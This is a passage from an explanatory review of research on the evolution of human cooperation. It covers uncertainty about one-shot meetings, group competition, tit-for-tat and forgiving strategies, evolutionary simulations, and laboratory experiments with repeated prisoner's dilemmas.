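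A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that b = 3, c = 1, and the partner plays tit-for-tat. In a ten-round meeting, a cooperator earns 2 per round, or 20 in total, while a defector earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. A player who defects because they mistake this meeting for a one-shot one therefore loses 17. If the chance of this mistake is 16%, defecting has an expected loss of 0.16 × 17 = 2.7 and an expected gain of only 0.84, because it saves 1 in the 84% of cases where the meeting really is one-shot. With a 7% chance, the two are closer, at 1.19 and 0.93.

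Delton and colleagues also ran simulations in which agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to believe a meeting was one-shot could evolve. The agents evolved to need so much evidence that they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot meetings and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

The result depends on which other strategies agents can use. McNally and Tanner objected that agents could only cooperate at once or defect forever. A player who could defect first and cooperate later might lose much less by defecting early. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) accepted that this could weaken selection for generosity but thought it would not change its direction.

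Zefferman then found mixes of strategies in which one-shot cooperation did not evolve. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty*, replied that in those mixes agents do better by defecting in the first round even when a meeting is certain to be long. Agents then lose nothing by mistaking a long meeting for a short one, so the original model also predicts defection. This is a fair defence of the model, but it narrows the conclusion. Uncertainty extends cooperation to one-shot meetings only if immediate cooperation already benefits agents in repeated ones. Delton and Krasnow say they assumed that reciprocity exists and did not try to explain it. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, also challenged the account.

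A similar dispute concerns quick and slow thinking. Bear and Rand proposed that selection can favour people who cooperate by intuition and use deliberation to defect when their choice has no future consequences, but never people who do the reverse. Jagau and van Veelen (2017), in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation*, showed that this depends on how the payoff lost by deliberating varies. With other distributions of this loss, selection can also favour people who defect by intuition and switch to cooperation when they realize there will be consequences.

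### Why repetition may not be enough

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, question whether repeated meetings would have produced cooperative people. They also test the rival hypothesis that cooperative people evolved because groups with many cooperators defeated groups with few.

In their model, players take turns and can cooperate to any degree. Suppose two players each start with 10 coins. The first mover gives the second as many of her coins as she likes, and the experimenter doubles the gift. The second mover then decides how many of his own 10 coins to give in return, and the experimenter doubles these too. If both give everything, each ends up with 20. If neither gives anything, each keeps 10. In a one-shot game, a second mover who cares only about money gives nothing, so a selfish first mover who foresees this gives nothing either.

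Each strategy in the model consists of an initial gift and a rule for responding to the partner's latest gift. Escalators give more than they received whenever they can, so two of them end up giving everything. De-escalators give less than they received, so two of them end up giving nothing. Ambiguous reciprocators give more than they received after a small gift and less after a large one, and two of them settle in between.

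Ambiguous reciprocity undoes cooperation. A lenient escalator gives 8 coins to a partner who gave nothing, 10 to a partner who gave 10, and amounts in between for gifts in between. A mutant gives 8 after receiving nothing but only 9 after receiving 10. When the two play many rounds, the mutant ends up giving about 9.0 coins per round and the escalator about 9.8. The mutant then earns 20.6 coins per round, more than the 20 an escalator earns with another escalator, so it can invade.

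A stricter escalator, who gives only 2 coins to a partner who gave nothing, would stop this kind of mutant. For each coin a partner holds back, the lenient escalator holds back 0.2 coins, which would have been worth 0.4 to the partner, while the strict one holds back 0.8, which would have been worth 1.6. Because gifts double in value, a partner loses by holding back if the escalator holds back more than half as much in response.

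When everyone is generous, strict and lenient escalators all give 10 from the start. Selection barely distinguishes between them, so chance can make the population lenient enough for ambiguous strategies to invade. De-escalators then displace the ambiguous strategies, and cooperation collapses. We should therefore not expect many ambiguous reciprocators today, even if they played this part in the past.

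Efferson and colleagues simulated 40 groups of 24 individuals. Cooperation evolved and lasted under many conditions when they ruled out ambiguous strategies, but when they allowed these strategies, it often appeared and never lasted. Playing 1,000 rounds instead of 100 made little difference, and cooperation remained very low even when gifts quadrupled in value instead of doubling. Letting players make mistakes, which can stabilize cooperation in some other models, didn't help either.

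This is a serious problem for Delton and colleagues' account, because a choice between tit-for-tat and permanent defection excludes slightly stingy strategies. The problem matters most when people can vary how much they help, as when they share food or look after each other's children. But Efferson and colleagues note that flexible strategies can also undermine cooperation in all-or-nothing games if players can respond to more past moves.

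### Group competition alone and combined with repetition

Efferson and colleagues tested group competition by itself by making every game one-shot. Each individual played once with a member of its own group and once with a member of a neighbouring group, using a separate strategy for each. Neighbouring groups then sometimes competed, and the group with more resources was more likely to win. In this model, cooperation within groups evolved only if three conditions were all met.

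- Only a third of each group's members moved to other groups in each generation. When two thirds moved, groups became too similar.
- Individuals moved before they played, not between playing and the group competition. Otherwise they carried the gains from cooperation away, sometimes to a rival group.
- The richer group had to win very reliably.

Who fights whom also matters. If a cooperative group wins and founds a new group next door, it may next fight that equally cooperative group, and cooperation then gives neither an advantage. The simpler model of group splitting described earlier avoids some of these difficulties because offspring always stay in their parent's group.

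When games within groups were repeated and groups also competed, cooperation often evolved in conditions where neither repetition nor competition alone produced it. It also reached far higher levels than the two separate effects added together, which Efferson and colleagues call super-additive cooperation. Repetition lets a group of escalators do well, and competition gives such groups an advantage over groups in which cooperation has started to decay. The differences between groups could be small, making up only about 4% to 7% of all the variation in strategies. Cooperation still did not evolve under every combination of conditions, but it no longer depended on getting all three details right.

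In these populations, individuals typically made large initial gifts to members of their own group and escalated, but made small gifts to outsiders and de-escalated.

### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues then played a one-shot version of the game with Ngenika and Perepka people, who live about 30 kilometres apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The two groups knew of each other, but nobody remembered any hostilities between them. Each player received 5 kina, about half of a high daily wage for a labourer. First movers gave between 0 and 5 kina. Before learning the amount, second movers decided how much they would give back for each of the six possible gifts. Players knew their partner's group but not their partner's identity, so the game was only partly anonymous.

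First movers were more generous to members of their own group, with odds of giving more than any particular amount 6.3 times as high as with outsiders. Second movers gave more after larger gifts, and their odds of giving more than any particular amount were 4.7 times as high with partners from their own group. They escalated with their own group and de-escalated with the other, as the model with both repetition and group competition predicts.

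The second movers provide the clearest evidence of one-shot cooperation, because they could gain nothing by giving money back. Even a selfish first mover might give if she expected a generous return.

The experiment is less decisive about evolution. It compared two groups from one region, with only around 70 first movers, judging by the reported degrees of freedom. If people evolved to expect repeated meetings, they would also be more generous within their group, because belonging to the same group suggests that two people will meet again. Efferson and colleagues reject this explanation because cooperation collapsed when they simulated repetition alone, not because the participants' behaviour ruled it out. Norms learned during a lifetime could also make people kinder to their own group.

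### What this means for the case for defection

The evolutionary case for defection assumes that people only ever interact in one-shot, anonymous, well-mixed settings and copy those who earn more. An experiment can make a game one-shot and anonymous, but the participants bring motives and habits from lives in which they meet people again and have reputations to protect. Most of the experiments are also too short for people to copy whoever earned the most. When half of the participants cooperate, this shows that people don't always choose what earns them the most in a single game, but not that cooperation could have evolved if all of life were like that game.

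According to the evolutionary explanations, cooperation with strangers could not have evolved if people had only ever met once, anonymously and at random. Delton and colleagues' explanation requires some meetings to be repeated, and Efferson and colleagues' requires both repeated meetings within groups and competition between groups. In Efferson and colleagues' simulations of one-shot play without group competition, individuals evolved to give little and de-escalate. A counterexample would be a population in which people had long met only once, anonymously and at random, and readily copied higher earners, but still kept giving up earnings to help strangers.

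## How repeated encounters make cooperation pay

When the same two players may meet again, each can decide whether to help based on how the other has treated her in earlier rounds. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. Helpers can then receive more help than defectors, even if pairs form at random and start out as strangers. Whether direct reciprocity makes cooperation worthwhile depends on w, the probability that the pair plays another round.

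### When tit-for-tat resists defectors

Tit-for-tat players cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. A pair plays 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or ten if w = 0.9. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, but a tit-for-tat player helps a defector only in the first. The table shows the average total earnings of the player on the left when b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9.

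| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | (b − c)/(1 − w) = 20 | −c = −1 |
| **Always defect** | b = 3 | 0 |

When nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat, a defector earns less than the others if b < (b − c)/(1 − w), which simplifies to

w > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, tit-for-tat is therefore stable against defectors if w is above one third.

The same condition removes any gain from defecting just once. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating saves c now, but her partner withholds b in the next round if there is one, so she gains only if c is greater than wb. A harsher threat doesn't lower the threshold. Even players who use the grim strategy, defecting forever after their partner's first defection, can sustain full cooperation only if w is at least c/b.

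But w > c/b only tells us what happens once tit-for-tat is common. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 to each partner and never gets anything back. Tit-for-tat players earn more than defectors only if their share of the population is above

c(1 − w) / (w(b − c))

| w | Average number of rounds | Share that tit-for-tat must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
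| 0.6 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

Repetition thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each strategy does best once it is common. Repetition is therefore better at sustaining cooperation than at getting it started. If players can only choose between these two strategies, tit-for-tat prevails in the long run when w is above 0.5. Under weak selection, the one-third rule implies that a single tit-for-tat player has a greater than 1/N chance of taking over when w is above 0.6.

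Tit-for-tat can get past the threshold by luck in a small population. It can also spread from a very low share if its players meet each other a little more often than they would by chance. At w = 0.9, a rare tit-for-tat player gains 20 from each partner who also plays tit-for-tat and loses 1 to each defector. She therefore does better than the defectors around her if more than one in 21 of her partners plays tit-for-tat.

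### Why a known last round unravels cooperation

Suppose both players know they will play exactly ten rounds. Two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each. A player who copies her partner through round nine and then defects in round ten earns 21 against tit-for-tat, because her partner has no later round in which to respond. Once everyone defects in round ten, nothing a player does in round nine can affect round ten. Two such players earn 18 each, and a player who starts defecting against them in round nine earns 19. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, then applies to round eight and so on back to the first round.

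García and van Veelen (2018) note in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that defection in every round is the only subgame perfect equilibrium of such a game. That is, it is the only pair of plans that neither player would want to change at any point, including points the game never reaches.

With an uncertain end, the argument has no last round to start from. At w = 0.9, players who have just finished a round can expect nine more on average, however many they have already played. Real relationships always end, but the argument still fails as long as players never know that a round is the last. In theory, a known upper limit restores it. If a game might stop at any time but can never go past round 100, players have no reason to cooperate in round 100, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round.

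Backward induction is demanding for players, and evolution may not reach the outcome it predicts. García and van Veelen point out that players with too little memory to count the rounds can't tell which is the last, so other equilibria become possible. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) considers populations whose members occasionally try other strategies. If they can choose only among simple conditional cooperators, defection from the start is a stable outcome when this experimentation is rare enough. With a wider choice of strategies, the population often never settles, even when experimentation is extremely rare.

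### Many possible equilibria

An uncertain end makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. According to the folk theorem, if w is large enough, players can reach any feasible pair of average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least the payoff for mutual defection.

With b = 3 and c = 1, for example, Ann might help Ben in every round while Ben helps Ann in every second round. Ann then earns an average of 0.5 per round and Ben 2.5. If each responds to any departure from this pattern by defecting forever, Ann still does better by keeping to it. The players could also take turns helping, which earns them an average of 1 each per round, or both help in every round, which earns them 2 each. Always defecting remains an equilibrium however large w is.

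The folk theorem does not determine which of these equilibria players will reach. To predict this, researchers have to specify how players acquire their strategies, which new strategies they try, and how often they make mistakes.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat players cope badly with mistakes. Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat and Ann defects by accident. Ben defects in the next round, while Ann cooperates. Ann then copies Ben's defection while Ben copies her cooperation, and they keep taking turns defecting. A second accident may restore cooperation, but it is equally likely to lead to mutual defection. Over a very long game, each player cooperates only half the time, however rare the mistakes are. The damage is smaller in a short game. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, the pair has an 82% chance of getting through ten rounds without a mistake.

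Generous tit-for-tat players always cooperate after their partner cooperates, and they also forgive some defections. Let f be the probability that they cooperate after a defection. A partner who defects once saves c, but lowers her chance of receiving help in the next round from 1 to f. In a very long game, this lapse doesn't pay if b(1 − f) > c, so the most that players can safely forgive is

f = 1 − c/b

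With b = 3 and c = 1, players can forgive up to two thirds of defections. At that limit, an accidental defection leads to only half a further defection on average. But defecting and cooperating then yield the same payoff, so players must be slightly stricter to make cooperation better. They must also be stricter if the game may end soon. At w = 0.9, the limit falls from 67% to 63%.

Win-stay, lose-shift players repeat their last move if it earned either of the two higher payoffs (T or R) and change it if it earned either of the two lower ones (P or S). Suppose again that Ann defects by accident. She earns T and defects again, while Ben earns S and switches to defection. Both now earn P, so both switch back to cooperation. Unlike tit-for-tat players, they recover from a mistake in two rounds.

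But win-stay, lose-shift players are easier to exploit. Against a permanent defector, they cooperate every other round, because mutual defection makes them switch. In a very long game, the defector earns b/2 per round, so the strategy resists defectors only if b is more than twice c. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* gives general conditions that imply both this limit and the limit on forgiveness. These conditions apply to memory-one strategies, which base each move only on what both players did in the previous round.

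Strategies that recover well from mistakes tend to have more trouble getting started. The next table shows average total earnings without mistakes when b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9.

| Strategy | Earns against itself | Earns against a defector | A defector earns against it | Share needed to spread among defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | −1 | 3 | 5.6% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving a third of defections | 20 | −4 | 12 | 33% |
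| Win-stay, lose-shift | 20 | −5.3 | 15.8 | 56% |

Tit-for-tat may therefore be good at establishing cooperation and a more forgiving strategy better at maintaining it.

The damage mistakes do also depends on which strategies are available. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), players in one set of models react in a fixed way to their partner's last move, so they forgive either every defection or none. Repetition favours cooperation among these players only if they never make mistakes. Players who also take their own last move into account can tolerate some errors, but frequent errors undermine cooperation for every type of strategy in these models.

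In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) call a strategy a "partner" if it is never the first to defect and can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. They identify the partners among strategies that respond to the other player's last n moves, and show that these partners still sustain cooperation when the other player has a longer memory. These results show which strategies can sustain cooperation, but not whether a population will adopt them.

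### Why no strategy is permanently secure

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous with a computer tournament in which strategies submitted by game theorists played each other for 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat won, but other strategies may still eventually take over a population of tit-for-tat players.

If nobody makes mistakes, unconditional cooperators do as well as the tit-for-tat players around them, because neither type ever defects first. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become common by chance. At w = 0.9, a defector earns 30 from an unconditional cooperator and 3 from a tit-for-tat player, while everyone else earns 20, so defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than 63% of the population. After the defectors have driven out the unconditional cooperators, the tit-for-tat players can recover if enough of them remain, but otherwise defection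 takes over.

*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that unconditional cooperation may even have an advantage over tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat players have to keep track of what their partner did, which may take time or energy. Unconditional cooperators save that effort, so selection can help them spread as long as defectors are rare.

García and van Veelen call this process an indirect invasion, in which a harmless newcomer spreads by chance and allows a second strategy to invade that could not have done so by itself. Defection is vulnerable to it as well. In a population of defectors, players of suspicious tit-for-tat, who defect first and then copy their partner, always defect too. They can become common by chance, but unlike permanent defectors, they will cooperate after their partner does. A newcomer who cooperates in the first two rounds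 before copying her partner can establish cooperation with them. At w = 0.9, she earns more than the defectors once about 10% of the population plays suspicious tit-for-tat.

If players can use any strategy, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game has such a route out. No strategy is evolutionarily stable, because other strategies always exist that behave identically in the current population and differ only in how they would respond to something that never happens there. García and van Veelen infer that greater intelligence would not end the cycles, and that how players come up with new strategies matters more for the level of cooperation.

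Their simulations support this account. Each strategy is a machine with a list of states. The current state determines the player's move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Mutations can add, delete or change states, so machines of any size can evolve. The payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 for each player in every round, and pairs play four rounds on average. Populations of 512 and 1,024 moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves away from an equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

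Early simulations may have made cooperation look more secure than it is because they were too short. A simulation Axelrod published in 1987 had populations of 20 and ran for at most 150 generations. Kristian Lindgren's simulations a few years later ran for up to 90,000 generations and showed long cycles.

Mistakes can slow the drift. If players sometimes defect by accident, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators behave differently, so selection can favor one over the other. Win-stay, lose-shift players who accidentally defect against an unconditional cooperator keep defecting, because defecting gives them a higher payoff. Unconditional cooperators then do worse than the rest of the population and can't easily become common.

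### How often cooperation prevails

Although every equilibrium can break down, a population might still cooperate nearly all the time if cooperation lasts long and returns quickly after collapsing. According to older theory, this requires a large benefit.

In *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, LaPorte and Nowak (2023) model a population in which everyone uses the same strategy and newcomers with random strategies arrive one at a time. A newcomer's strategy takes over if it earns more against the residents than they earn against each other. When strategies are limited to those that are more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, cooperation prevails in the long run only if b is more than about 3.4 times c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the population would therefore defect most of the time, even though generous tit-for-tat is an equilibrium.

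Less cooperative newcomers can invade unless a strategy rewards cooperation enough. A partner's cooperation must raise a player's own chance of cooperating by more than c/b, and only 44% of the strategies in question meet this condition when b = 3 and c = 1.

Repeated encounters can produce much more cooperation when players try random strategies more often, up to a point. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, simulated 100 players who could always defect, always cooperate, or play generous tit-for-tat, forgiving a tenth of defections. Cooperating gave the other player a benefit only 1.43 times the cost to the cooperator. When fewer than about 0.4% of players tried a random strategy at each update, nearly everyone defected nearly all the time. When between 2.5% and 6% did so, players cooperated about 90% of the time. Higher rates lowered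 cooperation again, because random choice outweighed selection.

Tkadlec and colleagues give two reasons why experimentation helps. It regularly produces new reciprocators, who sometimes become numerous enough to displace defectors. It also keeps a few defectors around when most people cooperate. These defectors take more from unconditional cooperators than from generous tit-for-tat players, so the population doesn't drift into unconditional cooperation.

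Population size also affects cooperation. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, compared strategies that remember one round with strategies that remember up to three. In well-mixed populations, the longer memory made little difference, and cooperation was high when the population and the benefit of cooperating were both large.

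*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) combined large populations with frequent mutation. Each player has a memory-one strategy, which sets a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In each generation, players play very long games with a few random partners, then either adopt a random new strategy or compare payoffs with another player and possibly copy that player's strategy. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, the population reached full cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma where that gave the highest joint payoff. With 100 players, many populations remained at low payoffs.

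Full cooperation evolved even when the benefit of helping barely exceeded its cost. When the cost was 95% of the benefit, populations of 1,000 under strong selection spent more than 90% of their time in a cooperative state at mutation rates from 0.03% to 4%. At some settings, cooperation remained high until the cost reached 99.7% of the benefit. This goes far beyond the older results and means that a low benefit doesn't by itself prevent direct reciprocity from working.

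Population size matters because large populations lose cooperation rarely and regain it quickly, although it still isn't permanently secure. At low mutation rates, a period of defection lasted on the order of 100,000 generations because strategies that could end it rarely appeared. At a rate of about 0.5%, it lasted only a few hundred generations. Cooperation usually ended because reciprocators drifted into being too lenient. In populations of 1,000, moderate mutation slowed this drift and made periods of cooperation up to 2.5 times as long, whereas in populations of 100, mutation only shortened them.

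For cooperation to evolve, selection must be strong, but not too strong. If players almost always copy whoever earned more, they have difficulty moving away from defection, because the first reciprocators usually earn less than the defectors around them. The kind of mutation also matters. In Nowak's main simulations, each of a new strategy's four probabilities had a two-thirds chance of being almost 0 or almost 1, so new strategies were often close to clear rules like tit-for-tat. When every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely, many games stayed at low payoffs.

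The games were also extremely long. In most simulations they never ended, and the shorter ones averaged 1,000 rounds. We can't tell from these results whether people who meet five or ten times would evolve to cooperate.

### When help can vary in size

Efferson and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from simulations in which players choose how much to give. Without competition between groups, repetition never sustained cooperation once ambiguous reciprocity was possible.

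Partial help lets players be slightly stingy, but that doesn't explain this result, because Nowak's players can be slightly stingy too, by cooperating a little less often. The lenient escalator, for example, gives 8 of her 10 coins after receiving nothing and all 10 after receiving 10. Someone who must give all or nothing can follow the same rule on average by giving everything with probability 0.8 after receiving nothing, and always after receiving 10. Over a long game, average earnings depend only on how much each player gives on average, so the two rules do equally well against corresponding partners.

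Both models also have the same limit on leniency. Because gifts double in value, b is twice c, and the most that players can safely forgive is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. The lenient escalator exceeds this limit by forgiving 80%, while the strict one forgives 20%. In both models, cooperation collapses when the population becomes too lenient by chance. We still need to explain why Nowak's large populations stay within the limit for so long and return to it so quickly.

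Some differences between the models, such as game length and the size of the benefits, probably matter little. Longer games and larger benefits hardly helped cooperation in Efferson and colleagues' simulations, while Nowak found cooperation at much lower benefits. The simulated players in Efferson and colleagues' study respond only to the partner's last gift, which rules out win-stay, lose-shift. But this restriction can't by itself explain why cooperation failed there, because Tkadlec and colleagues found high cooperation among players limited in the same way.

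Population size is a more plausible explanation. Efferson and colleagues had 960 individuals, nearly as many as the 1,000 in Nowak's successful populations, but these individuals played and competed to reproduce only within their groups of 24. Chance has more influence in small groups, although migration partly offsets this.

The kinds of new strategies that arise may matter even more. In Nowak's model, mutation can turn any strategy into a completely different one, and often produces strict reciprocators and outright defectors. In Efferson and colleagues' model, changing one end of an escalator's response rule is enough to create an ambiguous reciprocator. Nowak cites two earlier studies, by García and Traulsen and by Stewart and Plotkin, in which players cooperated less when new strategies had to resemble existing ones.

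The studies also model mistakes differently. Nowak's players nearly always had at least a 0.01% chance of doing the opposite of what their rule suggested, and cooperation fell in some games when this chance reached about 1%. Efferson and colleagues tested players who never made mistakes and players whose gifts usually deviated from what their strategy specified. Rare mistakes might favour cooperation more than either, since they reveal who is too lenient without disrupting most relationships.

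Researchers could test which of these differences matters by running the game with variable gifts in a single population of 1,000, with frequent mutations that often produce extreme strategies. If cooperation lasted, the small groups or the supply of new strategies, not the variable gifts, would explain why repetition failed in Efferson and colleagues' model.

Which model is more realistic also matters for human evolution. Small groups resemble the bands in which our ancestors probably lived, and genes do not usually change a person's whole strategy at once. Nowak's assumptions fit cultural learning better, since people can copy many others and try very different approaches. Tkadlec and colleagues point to experiments in which people tried new strategies far more often than models with rare mutation assume. Repetition may therefore explain learned cooperative habits better than inherited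 cooperative instincts.

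## Repetition in the laboratory, with known and unknown partners

In theory, two people who keep meeting can settle into full cooperation, constant defection or many patterns in between. Experiments show which of these outcomes people reach. In most experiments, pairs play a prisoner's dilemma over computers without learning each other's names, but each player keeps the same partner throughout a game and sees every move that partner makes. In a few, players get a new, unidentified partner every round.

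### Games with an uncertain end

Experimenters can't run an endless game, but they can stop a game at random, a method that Roth and Murnighan introduced in 1978. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had a participant roll a four-sided die in front of everyone after each round. The pairs then played another round with probability 1/2 or 3/4, depending on the game, so games lasted two or four rounds on average.

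The 198 UCLA students who played under this rule cooperated 9% of the time in one-shot games, 27% when w was 1/2 and 38% when w was 3/4. These figures exclude the first three games under each rule, when players were still learning.

To test whether the chance of further rounds affects cooperation apart from the length of the game, Dal Bó had another 192 students play games of fixed length, including games of two and four rounds. In the first round, 46% of players cooperated if the game would last four rounds on average, and 35% if it would last exactly four. In the fourth round, the rates were 35% and 11%. Players therefore responded to the chance of further rounds, not just to the number of rounds.

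Players also responded to small differences in payoffs. Dal Bó used two versions of the game. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in the first if w is at least 0.45, but in the second only if w is at least 0.54. When w was 1/2, both players cooperated in 19% of rounds in the first version and 3% in the second.

Older experiments had found weaker effects. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% when w rose from about 0.1 to 0.9. Their participants played a single game under each condition, against an opponent who followed a fixed strategy. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 later papers and estimated that the effect would be much larger with practice. With the same payoffs, the same increase in w would raise cooperation from 49% to 62% in a player's first game,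 but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

### How sure a player must be of her partner

Even experienced players often fail to cooperate when a cooperative equilibrium exists. One reason is strategic uncertainty, or doubt about which strategy the partner will use. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) proposed a way to measure how much of this doubt players can have and still cooperate.

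Suppose a player is choosing between the unforgiving grim strategy and defecting from the start, and expects her partner to do one or the other. In one of Dal Bó and Fréchette's games, each player earned 40 points for mutual cooperation and 25 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. With w = 3/4, the game lasts four rounds on average.

| Total points, on average | Partner plays grim | Partner always defects |
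|---|---|---|
| **Play grim** | 4 × 40 = 160 | 12 + 3 × 25 = 87 |
| **Always defect** | 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 | 4 × 25 = 100 |

Grim earns her 35 points more than defecting if her partner is cooperative and 13 fewer if he isn't. It is therefore the better bet if she thinks the chance of a cooperative partner is above 13/(13 + 35), or 27%. In general, this confidence threshold is

(P − S) / [(P − S) + L × R − T − (L − 1) × P]

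where L = 1/(1 − w) is the average number of rounds. If w falls to 1/2, the game lasts only two rounds on average. Grim then gains just 5 points against a cooperative partner and still risks 13, so the threshold rises to 72%. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in both cases, but it is much easier to abandon in the second.

Economists call this threshold the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. In the donation game, tit-for-tat spreads only if its share of the population exceeds this threshold. When the threshold is below 50%, cooperation is risk dominant, meaning it is the better choice for someone who thinks a partner is equally likely to use either strategy.

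Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students at New York University play between 23 and 77 games each, changing partners between games. They varied w and the payoff for mutual cooperation.

| Mutual cooperation pays | w | Confidence threshold | First-round cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | Cooperation never pays | 10% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 81% | 26% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 72% | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 38% | 39% |
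| 40 | 3/4 | 27% | 61% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 16% | 85% |

Practice widened these gaps. Between the first ten rounds of a session and rounds 111 to 120, first-round cooperation fell from 29% to 6% where no cooperative equilibrium existed. It fell from 31% to 22% where one existed but the threshold was above 50%, and rose from 47% to 71% where the threshold was below 50%. Even so, cooperation ended lower than it began in three of the nine sessions in this last category.

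The pooled data, from 2,415 people, follow the same pattern. By their seventh game, 56% of players started by cooperating where cooperation was risk dominant, and 16% where it wasn't. But risk dominance didn't guarantee much cooperation. Two treatments with w = 7/8 had thresholds of 5% and 35%. At the start of their seventh game, 86% of players cooperated in the first treatment and roughly a third in the second, where cooperating with a defector was far more costly.

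In these experiments, cooperation becomes common only when it remains the better choice for a player who has serious doubts about her partner. This contradicts the assumption, often made by economists, that players who can sustain cooperation will do so. The confidence threshold may not be the best measure of this effect, because a simpler measure, how far w exceeds the level at which cooperation becomes risk dominant, predicts behaviour about as well. The two measures are too closely correlated in existing experiments to tell which is better.

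### What players learn and which strategies they use

Past partners influence players' choices, as we would expect if players cooperate only when they are confident enough in their partner. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though their new partner was probably someone else. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of 15 rounds than after one of five. In a related test, most people could work out how long games would last on average, so players may have been learning from long games how valuable cooperation is rather than how often games continue. Because early luck affects later choices, two groups playing under the same rules can end up cooperating at very different rates.

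Researchers can estimate which strategies people use by finding the mixture that best fits their choices. Tit-for-tat, grim and always defecting account for most behaviour when players see each other's moves accurately. Few people use win-stay, lose-shift, despite its success in some simulations, and few cooperate unconditionally.

People become more forgiving when moves can go wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues ran games in which a computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, and players saw only the resulting moves. Many still cooperated. Strategies that start by cooperating and either wait before punishing or later return to cooperation accounted for 74% of play, compared with 47% without errors. Some players punished only after two or three defections in a row. This fits the theory that harsh reciprocators suffer most from mistakes.

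### When everyone knows the last round

Backward induction predicts that players who know which round is last will defect from the start. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, re-analysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which people played up to 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Half the sessions combined a high temptation to defect with a low payoff for cooperating alone, and the other half used milder payoffs.

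The confidence threshold is also a rough guide for these games if L is the fixed number of rounds. It is not exact because even a player whose partner plays grim would do better by defecting in the last round.

| Payoffs | Rounds | Confidence threshold | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 4 | Above 80% | Fell to about 20% |
| Mild | 4 | 41% | Mostly 40–60% |
| Harsh | 8 | 41% | Mostly 40–60% |
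| Mild | 8 | 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |

The middle two rows are the most informative because their thresholds are the same. Players cooperated about equally often in these two games, although one was twice as long as the other. This counts against the explanation researchers had often given, that people cooperate more in longer games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because players can gain more from cooperating, while a player who trusts the wrong partner still loses only once.

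Cooperation unraveled from the end, but slowly. With practice, people learned to cooperate up to some round and defect from then on. At first this increased cooperation in the early rounds, because beginners had often defected and then tried to cooperate again. But players who expected their partner to defect in round seven had a reason to defect in round six. In the eight-round game with mild payoffs, the most common round for cooperation to break down became about one round earlier for every ten games played. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether practice increases cooperation, probably because they stopped at different points in this process.

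Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and used it to simulate many more games. In the mild eight-round game, some people still cooperated in early rounds after 1,000 games, though cooperation was declining. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. So players may be moving toward the outcome backward induction predicts, but too slowly to reach it in any realistic amount of time.

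### Playing a robot that never forgives

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had 100 students play 24 games against a computer program to find out how people behave when they are certain how their partner will play. The students knew that the program played grim, and the screen showed its next move before they chose their own. With the payoffs in this experiment, a player earned more by always cooperating if w was above 0.5 and by always defecting if w was below 0.5.

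First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at w = 0.1 to 76% at w = 0.7. This is a much stronger response to w than people show when they play each other, which supports the idea that doubt about the partner normally discourages them from cooperating.

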